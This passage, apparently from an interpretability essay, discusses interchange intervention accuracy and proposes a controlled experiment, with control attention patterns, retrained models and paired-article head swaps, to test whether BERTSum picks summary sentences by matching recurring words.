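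The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the share of swaps in which the proposed algorithm and the network give the same output. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports an explanation only for the pairs of inputs tested and doesn't prove an exact match. It also matters which model researchers test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to train a chosen causal structure into a network. Finding that structure in the trained network is not evidence of how an earlier network worked.

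### A decisive experiment

To test whether BERTSum chooses sentences by matching words, an experiment would have to study both BERTSum and models retrained with the pattern. It could work as follows:

1. **State the hypothesis precisely.** For example, BERTSum scores a sentence higher the more of its words recur elsewhere in the article, and the matching-token heads supply this information.
2. **Choose control patterns.** One should allow each word as many positions as the matching-token pattern does, at similar distances, but choose them at random. Another should come from heads that ranked as unimportant.
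3. **Impose every pattern on both kinds of model.** In BERTSum, the researchers would replace the weights of the matching-token heads without retraining. They would also train new models with each pattern, using several random seeds.
4. **Write pairs of articles and record predictions.** In one article of each pair, a word that recurs elsewhere gives way to a similar word that doesn't. Length and order stay the same. Before running the models, the researchers record which sentences should enter or leave the summary.
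5. **Swap the heads' outputs within each pair.** They then count how often the summary changes as predicted, and repeat the swap with equally important heads that don't follow the pattern.

The comparisons with control patterns would separate learning from reliance:

| | Pattern beats controls in retrained models | No better than controls in retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| **Pattern beats controls in BERTSum** | It helps learning, and BERTSum probably relies on it | BERTSum probably relies on it, but new models gain nothing specific from it |
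| **No better than controls in BERTSum** | It helps learning, with no evidence that BERTSum relies on it | No evidence for either claim |

The swaps would then test why the model selects particular sentences. Only pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a change should count. If it predicted a change for only 10% of the pairs, a model unaffected by the swapped values would still match the predictions 90% of the time. Pairs in which a later sentence should replace an earlier one would be particularly useful, because a model that selects sentences by position would leave the summary unchanged.

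Hayes and colleagues have done something like the replacement half of this experiment. In models they did not retrain, they compared matched programs with wrong ones and with deletion. But they measured overall perplexity and accuracy, and did not predict which answers would change. For BERTSum, the replacements and swaps would require no training. The retrained models would take more compute, since Li and colleagues trained each of their summarizers for 50,000 steps and every control pattern would need several such runs.
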